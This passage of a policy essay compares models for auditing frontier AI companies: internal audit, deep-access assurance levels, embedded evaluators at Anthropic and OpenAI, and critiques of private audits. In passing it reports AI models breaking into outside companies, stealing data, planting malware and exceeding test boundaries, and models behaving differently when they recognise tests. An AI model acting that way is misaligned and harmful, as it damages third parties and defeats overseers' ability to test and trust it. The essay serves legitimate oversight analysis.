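Outside evaluators already test particular models and safeguards. In December 2025, however, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance over AI companies' wider governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The risks from staff using powerful models before release also went largely unchecked. Some of their sample tests show what internal audit could add. An auditor could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the released model is the one the company tested, or search the board's minutes for a release that went ahead despite unresolved safety objections. The auditor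 could also ask for a case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release. If the company can't find one, the framework may not be influencing its decisions, or no model may yet have come close to the framework's limits.

On staffing, they favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. The company could then restrict the most sensitive material to its own auditors. A fully outsourced team can start sooner but has to learn how the company works. The mix of in-house and outside staff can change over time. The British bank Monzo fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outside firms, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

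Annual audits are standard in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual finding could describe a model the company has replaced three times. They propose annual audits of slow-changing matters such as governance, rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after a serious incident, and automated checks where possible. They also argue that internal auditors who can't see technical evidence should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

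This is a careful design, but the paper contains no results from a frontier AI company that has tried it.

### What the assurance profession offers

Auditors argue that they already have the rules that AI safety assurance requires. They have the standards on evidence in ISAE 3000 and long-standing rules against conflicts of interest and reviewing their own work.

California's new law on AI auditors contains similar rules, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes. An auditor may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for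 at least ten years. They must also register with the state and file a written procedure that refers to recognised standards, including those of national auditing bodies. Registration becomes compulsory from January 2029, although Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to carry out parts of the scheme sooner. AI companies don't have to buy an audit, but having one may reduce their liability for harm.

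The audit profession also has inspectors who check its work. According to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, the PCAOB examines how a firm is led, how it chooses clients and how it pays its partners, since pay affects the choices they make on every audit. Its inspectors also review individual audits, which they choose based on risk. They are at the four largest firms all year and review 50 to 60 audits annually. However, because the PCAOB inspects audits of companies' accounts, its inspectors wouldn't review AI safety engagements, though its pressure on a firm's general habits might carry over to that work. Inspecting those engagements would require a new body or a wider mandate for the PCAOB.

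The profession's size is another advantage. The four largest firms employ well over a million people, who already know how to plan an engagement, document it and present bad news to a board. The firms also have cybersecurity specialists whose methods suit much of the system-level work that Gomez and colleagues describe. But few of their staff can judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge is any good. Illinois now requires audits of AI developers, and Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Schuett saw the same shortage inside companies, where few candidates know both AI and internal audit. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. The big firms could probably do this faster than anyone else, but their current headcount is a poor guide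 to how many qualified AI auditors they could supply in 2027.

These firms would also make money from the work. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* for EY, one of the four largest firms, about five weeks after the signing. It appeared among EY's assurance publications, and one of its authors is a partner in risk consulting, which EY also sells. Two days later, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman asked who audits the AI auditors, in an article whose headline described a giant loophole in the Accord (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). According to its author note, Schellman sells the accredited AI assurance services that the article discusses. The profession's arguments may still be right, but its financial interest is a reason to examine its claims about capacity closely.

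### Keeping up with the technology

Supporters also say audits can adapt faster than detailed laws. Kupor told Curi that the worst thing the government could do is "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules that have unintended consequences. The National Law Review analysis similarly argues that a rule specifying every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and independent tests might last much longer.

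Gomez and colleagues give an example of how quickly AI risks can change. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. A board could respond to such a change by approving a new audit plan at its next meeting, whereas Congress and the SEC took more than a year after Enron collapsed to put the audit committee rule in place, which was fast for legislation.

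A duty to have "effective" controls stays useful over time partly because it doesn't define "effective", but someone then has to keep the definition current. Gadinis wants an independent standards board to do this rather than a federal agency. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so an AI regulator would too.

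Gadinis takes his precedent from accounting. In 1973, the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. He says it remained a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 it became a board whose full-time members had given up their ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

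This history is better evidence that private standards can work than that they can develop quickly. The standard-setters took 28 years to become independent, and did so under pressure from a public regulator. The Accord's signatories, who are to write their own standards, are at roughly the same stage as the accountants were in 1973.

### What supporters don't claim

The model's more careful supporters make modest claims for it. Schuett calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient. He warns that it adds friction and that executives can gain influence over it, and he doesn't want to rely on companies to adopt it voluntarily. Under Gadinis's proposal, auditors would verify that each company met the standard, but a company could meet a poor standard and still release a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues note that an audit of monitoring systems can assess whether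 the company would catch a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Supporters of corporate-style audits claim that they would make companies more disciplined and their directors more accountable. In the case of the deleted logs, a successful audit would mean that the company kept its evidence, investigated each case it knew about and had a named team responsible for the repair. The auditor still couldn't tell the board how many customers had obtained malware from the model without anyone noticing.

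## The case for technical auditors with deep access

People who want outside technical auditors for AI companies expect auditors who rely on records and interviews to miss the most serious problems. For example, to find out whether a company's filters stop people from using its model to write malware, auditors would have to attack the filters, count how often the attacks work, and search a sample of the year's unflagged conversations for malware. That takes engineers who can recognise malware, a copy of the model to attack, and access to the logs.

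An auditor who compares an AI company's test results with its release checklist is in much the same position as the auditors at McKesson & Robbins, because the company wrote both documents. Rerunning the tests on the model that customers use would be the equivalent of inspecting the stock.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a company's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the company's own policies, the law and industry best practices. The audit would therefore cover both compliance and adequacy. It must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information." They don't consider a company's internal audit unit independent enough to do this work.

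The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that develops and promotes auditing standards but doesn't carry out audits. At its launch in January 2026, Brundage said it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could price AI risks more easily if audits were common. Several of the paper's other authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models and would probably get more work from wider auditing. Not every author endorsed every claim in the paper.

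### What outsiders miss without access

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access to models that ordinary customers have. That access excludes models that companies run only internally and versions with fewer safeguards that they give to some customers. Companies also keep details of their safeguards secret, often for the good reason that attackers would use them.

Even well-connected testers can lack the evidence they need. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

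An auditor can also be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might approve the public chatbot and never see an internal tool that has broader permissions. Engineers might relax a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm inside an agent that links many small steps. Or the chatbot might be well protected while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them without having to get past the chatbot's filters.

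Proponents of deep access want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its models, who makes safety decisions, and how it uses its computing hardware. Without checking hardware use, auditors could easily miss a large, unannounced training run.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

No company will open everything to every auditor, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). ISAE 3000's two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, differ mainly in how much work the practitioner does, while the AALs also differ in how much the auditor accepts without verifying.

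At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks on one AI system. It can send prompts to several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning, and switch some safety filters on and off. It also interviews a few key staff and sees a limited set of internal documents. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing, the team found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The team takes most of the company's statements at face value and would be unable to detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000, though they stress that all their estimates are very uncertain.

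An AAL-2 audit takes months, might cost $1 million or more, and covers company practices and one or more systems. Auditors get partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of its logs, and records of how the company allocates computing power. They read past incident reports and the records behind release decisions, and they interview staff in safety, security, policy and engineering. They also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results, or a gap between the written policy and what people do. But the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they could miss a secret training run or a long-running cover-up.

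AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The auditors stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and have full access to the models, including their weights. They continuously see internal messages about safety. They also track how computing power is used, so a large secret training run would leave the use of many chips unexplained. This access should reveal most concealment, but not a conspiracy sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring equipment.

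At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do it. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check the chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion or a secret flaw built into the hardware. An audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year.

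In January 2026, only AAL-1 existed. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment beginning soon. A safety audit available this winter can therefore catch mistakes and perhaps carelessness, but it can't withstand determined lying by the company.

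### Model evaluations, audits and continuous monitoring

Newspapers and companies often use "audit" or "independent assessment" to describe different kinds of work. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, separates its evaluations of models from its reviews of companies' risk assessments. The confusion goes back years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats that METR had described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, not the formal arrangements it thought third-party evaluators should have.

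A model evaluation tests a particular version of a model. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. An evaluation like this can support a conclusion about what a model can do. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). But a model evaluation can't show whether managers would delay a release if the results were bad.

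In an audit of an organisation, the auditor might report, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a certain model and that the auditor's team got the same results when it repeated the company's tests. In an early step towards this kind of audit, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Such evidence shows how a company reached its conclusion about a risk, but it goes out of date when the company changes its models or procedures.

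Continuous monitoring addresses that problem with automated tools that record changes to the AI system and alert the auditor when it no longer matches the one the auditor examined. If an engineer turns off a filter in June, the March conclusion lapses until somebody checks the new configuration. Brundage and colleagues would combine such tools with reviews after new releases and periodic reviews like those Gomez and colleagues propose for internal audit. Monitoring can establish that the March conclusion still applies, but not that it was correct. The monitoring in the White House Accord is different because it is meant to catch models misbehaving.

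### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. A conventional tester usually receives a model near the end of its development, but an embedded evaluator could watch the training, ask engineers why a model behaved strangely, and look for similar cases in the logs.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party audits and government powers to block dangerous models (reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block*, 2026). On 12 September, he published an essay urging the industry to slow down (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). That month he also pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,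 quickly endorsed the idea, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company computers, desks, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

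So far METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

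According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks an evaluator of its most advanced models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic's lowest tier lacks freedom to publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the work as part of its commitments under the Accord. The table sets out the terms, which thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length.

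| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see | Publication and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including saved versions from during training; training data; flagged behaviour; approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
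| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward for success at tasks) | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Covers one run; a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; a longer study planned for 2027 |
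| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish what it learns |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed and the most like an assurance engagement. Over four months, six Apollo researchers will test OpenAI's claims that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's reports will list any questions it couldn't assess.

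OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

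This falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

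Fear of being fired, as well as contracts, can limit what employees say. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Their former colleagues may now be careful around Apollo's researchers even when OpenAI has approved the conversation.

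As thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nobody is therefore auditing OpenAI as an organisation, although Apollo's access to training records goes beyond AAL-1. METR's work at Anthropic this autumn came somewhat closer to AAL-2, with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, but it focused on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

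### Objections and replies

AI companies worry most that deep access will expose their secrets. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, and the details most relevant to safety are often valuable to competitors too. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. The researchers suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

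That protects secrets from leaking through the evaluator, but readers of the public report still can't see the evidence. After METR published its findings on the pace of Anthropic's research, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could also help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. METR's right to criticise redactions helps by giving readers an opinion on them that doesn't come from Anthropic.

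Outside access could also make it easier to steal a model's weights, because every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another target. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its public infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outside testing also carries risks from the models themselves. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners.

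Embedding evaluators reduces this risk, much of which comes from testing on the evaluator's own systems. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer, OpenAI staff accompanied their researchers on site, and the laptops never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under this arrangement, they could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report. Engineers are also developing secure computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

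The shortage of people is harder to solve. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, which rotate and draw on decades of established practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

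A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would become a field of its own under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, attracting engineers, security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers. METR has already raised about $71 million in commitments over six months this year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist firms, or that large accounting firms could partner with groups like METR. But it takes years to train people, and the Accord gives companies until the end of December to hire their auditors.

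Even a large and skilled team would have to work with immature tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user's question, which is a poor way to test an agent that works for hours. METR warned that its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the methods it chose. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier research. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

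An evaluator who is willing to say they can't reach a conclusion is more trustworthy than one who always reaches one, but the board can't act on a refusal. Deep access offers a better option. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion in the records of OpenAI's internal use of its models, when the models were doing ordinary work and had less reason to suspect a test.

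## The case that private auditing gives false comfort

Better access would give auditors better evidence, but some critics doubt private auditing altogether. They fear that a clean report will reassure the public and Congress even if the company is unsafe, which could be worse than having no report. Their reasons, which don't depend on one another, concern what audits do to organisations, how auditors compete for clients, who can enforce the Accord, and how much damage a failure could cause.

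### How organisations learn to pass audits

Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits often have harmful side effects on the organisations that undergo them. Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, had watched auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. The argument runs roughly as follows:

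1. Outsiders want proof that an organisation does its work well, but they can't easily judge the work itself. No auditor can sit through every lecture or read everything an AI agent does.
2. The auditor therefore examines the organisation's system for checking itself, including its policies, records and reviews.
3. The organisation produces more of what the auditor can examine. It writes procedures, sets targets and keeps evidence that staff met them.
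4. Staff shift their effort to those records. Some come to treat the targets as the job, while others keep the paperwork tidy so that the auditor leaves the real work alone.
5. The auditor reports that the system works, and readers take this as a finding about the work.
6. When something goes wrong anyway, people blame the particular auditor or procedure and ask for more auditing.

Suppose an AI company requires an engineer to investigate every alert from its monitoring program within 24 hours, and an auditor checks the time stamps on 40 alerts. Engineers who want a good result learn to close alerts before the deadline, whether or not they understand them. Someone then makes the program less sensitive so that there are fewer alerts to close. Nobody has lied and the auditor's conclusion is correct, but the company now watches its models less closely.

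Researchers call it "audit washing" when an audit lends credibility to a system that doesn't deserve it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples, and finds that a loosely designed standard can contribute to the problem, because an auditor can plausibly claim to have followed it without producing what its writers wanted. The paper also cites studies of a New York City law on auditing hiring software, under which an audit might comply while only partly assessing bias. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) similarly think that AI companies' internal audits easily become "safety-washing".

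Supporters of technical audits can answer that their auditors check more than the company's records. An auditor who attacks the filters or reruns the company's tests examines the work itself, so the argument fails at its second step. This is a good reply, but tests can become targets too. Manheim and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a mathematics test for which OpenAI secretly had the questions and many of the answers. Even a company that never trains on such material can favour whichever version of a model happens to do well on it. Auditors would need to keep some tests secret and change them often.

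In a 1994 article in The Independent, Power wrote that audits, often very demanding ones, are necessary, and that business and public bodies tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. His complaint was that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace other forms of accountability. On that view, the Accord does little harm if Congress also legislates, but much more if Congress decides the auditors have dealt with the problem. The officials who hope audits and boards can rival government oversight are close to proposing the displacement Power warned about.

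### How auditors compete for clients

Power's argument applies even to auditors who are careful and honest. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst with a doctorate from RAND, thinks competition would also make them less careful. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026) responds to proposals under which AI companies would choose among private verifiers licensed by the government and gain some protection from lawsuits in return.

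Suppose a company wants to release a model in May. One verifier asks for ten weeks and $1 million, while another offers the minimum the rules allow in two weeks for $300,000. Both are licensed, so the company hires the second. The first then has to cut its tests or lose clients. Scholl expects every verifier to end up offering the government's minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible, because anything else is "bad business".

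Punishment should deter this, but Scholl thinks it is too weak and comes too late. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen's clients did abandon it after Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The credit rating agencies that approved bad mortgage investments before 2008 were penalized about a decade later, and the penalties were never large enough to threaten their survival. An agency that had refused to approve those investments would have lost business immediately.

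Customers may not demand strict checks either. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could be inside during a fire. But some buyers of AI may think the maker of a lightly checked product has concentrated on useful features, particularly if other people would bear most of the harm. A government could assign verifiers at random to stop companies from shopping around. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the verifiers' tests.

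The Accord's auditors have even less to lose, since they don't need a licence. The Accord also has only six signatories, so a specialist firm that offends one could lose a large part of its market. But for a big accounting firm, AI safety work would be a tiny share of revenue, and a scandal could damage the rest.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, defend licensed verifiers by comparing them with what exists now. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes the idea, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, helped to develop it. They point out that the public knows about this summer's hacking incidents only because the AI companies disclosed them. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into outside companies only when it reviewed its records months later. The models had stolen data in one case and planted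 malware in another. No independent institution would have discovered the break-ins if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

They also think that METR, Apollo Research, security companies and audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but that no system yet requires and rewards independent evaluation. Scholl's objection is about the rewards, because a verifier with excellent engineers can still have a financial reason to give them only two weeks for the work.

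Whether a weak verifier is worse than none depends partly on what a company gets for passing. If a certificate protects the company from lawsuits, a weak audit removes that deterrent. The Accord offers no such protection, so the main danger of a weak audit under it is complacency.

### Whether anyone can enforce the Accord

Even a rigorous auditor can't make a company act on a report. Two days after the signing, Connor Martin examined this problem in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin is a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. Martin's team negotiated agreements that set the conditions on which companies could go ahead. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable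 and enforceable.

For example, a foreign buyer of an American health company might have to keep patients' records on servers in the United States. The condition is effective if it keeps the records away from a foreign government. It is verifiable if an inspector can find out where the records are, and monitorable if the government can keep checking. It is enforceable if the company would face consequences for moving them. The government has leverage in these negotiations because the president can block the deal.

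Martin applies the same test to the Accord and finds nothing in it that legally compels the signatories to change their behaviour. They "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would immediately strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards. Martin's reading is slightly harsh, because the Accord's closing lines do express a commitment.

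The December deadlines have since made part of the Accord verifiable. In January, anyone will be able to check whether a company has named its auditor, though perhaps not what the auditor found. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that no federal agency is in charge of supervising compliance. The Accord's effectiveness will depend on standards that the companies have yet to write, and Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

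Martin considers the commercial incentives more important than the wording. A company has a business reason to move money into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on making its models more capable. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, although revenue grew by more than 1,000% to $4.6 billion. A company in that position can easily calculate what a month's delay would cost but can't put a figure on the hack that the delay might have prevented.

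David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, replies that existing law already punishes neglect, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Safety advocates answer that the law applies only after the damage is done. Another defence is that the Accord is a first step, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start" as he signed it. That defence will be easier to judge once Congress has had time to act. Martin compares the Accord to the more detailed voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023.

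### When a failure is too large to learn from

Financial auditing improved mainly in response to failures. Auditors began to inspect stock after McKesson & Robbins, and Congress made independent audit committees compulsory after Enron. Investors and lenders lost a great deal of money each time, but the economy survived. Society might not be able to recover and learn from the worst AI failures in the same way. If a model helped someone release an engineered virus, the victims would include people who had never bought a share or used the product, and no court could compensate most of them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

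AI audits are also harder to evaluate than financial audits because there are far fewer companies to learn from. If 1% of 4,000 listed companies had a serious accounting failure each year, investigators could study about 40 cases a year to learn what auditors miss. Suppose instead that each of six AI companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of the others. The chance of ten years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the audits worked, even though the risk over that decade was about 45%.

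Auditors might also arrive too late or test for the wrong risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) stresses that the risks begin during development, when a model could escape control or be stolen, so an audit timed to a product's release would miss them. Manheim and colleagues recall that people once assumed models that only produced text couldn't carry out long projects. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together to carry out such projects. No earlier internal audit had tested for this risk, because it seemed speculative.

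Defenders can reply that AI companies also have small failures. This summer's break-ins did limited damage and showed that test environments were less secure than their owners thought. Airlines and their regulators learn a lot from near misses, and an independent auditor could collect such cases across AI companies. But this works only for failures that someone notices, and Anthropic missed its own for months. A model deliberately hiding its behaviour would also leave fewer near misses to study than one that clumsily broke into a server.

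The catastrophe argument also applies to government inspectors, since they would have the same short record to learn from. It is a better argument for letting someone stop a dangerous project in advance than for preferring government inspectors to private auditors.

### What critics would do instead

**Public inspectors.** Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that government staff do some of the auditing. It compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and finds that public bodies tend to be more involved where the risks are severe and uncertain, safety is hard to verify and the information is sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies help collect the evidence and then judge it themselves.

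The study recommends direct public involvement in the AI tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit governance and security under public oversight, and test models from the outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work. The study describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangements prevent more accidents.

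The usual reply is that governments don't understand the technology. Fathom argues that AI develops much faster than oversight and is too complex for most regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose experts quickly jailbroke GPT-5.5, is a strong counterexample. Two other objections to public auditing are harder to dismiss: political pressure and capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A new AI agency would be no better protected than the PCAOB was when the SEC removed most of its members. Scholl uses vaccines to argue that private verifiers can't insulate facts from politics, but the example counts at least as much against a public agency.

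Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before it trained or released its most powerful models. Unlike an auditor, the licensing agency could refuse permission before anyone was hurt. But it would need rules for deciding, and Manheim and colleagues warn that regulation often becomes a static barrier. They prefer a standards board that keeps auditing methods current, although such a board couldn't block a release by itself. Licensing could also protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, advises against new regulatory machinery that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

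**Liability and insurance.** Companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it, whatever their auditors conclude. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance. Insurers have more reason than auditors to judge risks accurately, because they have to pay claims on the risks they misjudge, while auditors usually keep their fees.

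However, an insurer needs reliable information to set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' controls. Freedman and Hadfield therefore think independent verification must come before insurance.

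Liability is also limited because neither a company nor its insurer can pay more than it has. Once the damages from a disaster exceed that amount, further damage costs them nothing. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that liability can be useful but doesn't resolve the biggest concerns, according to openparliament.ca.

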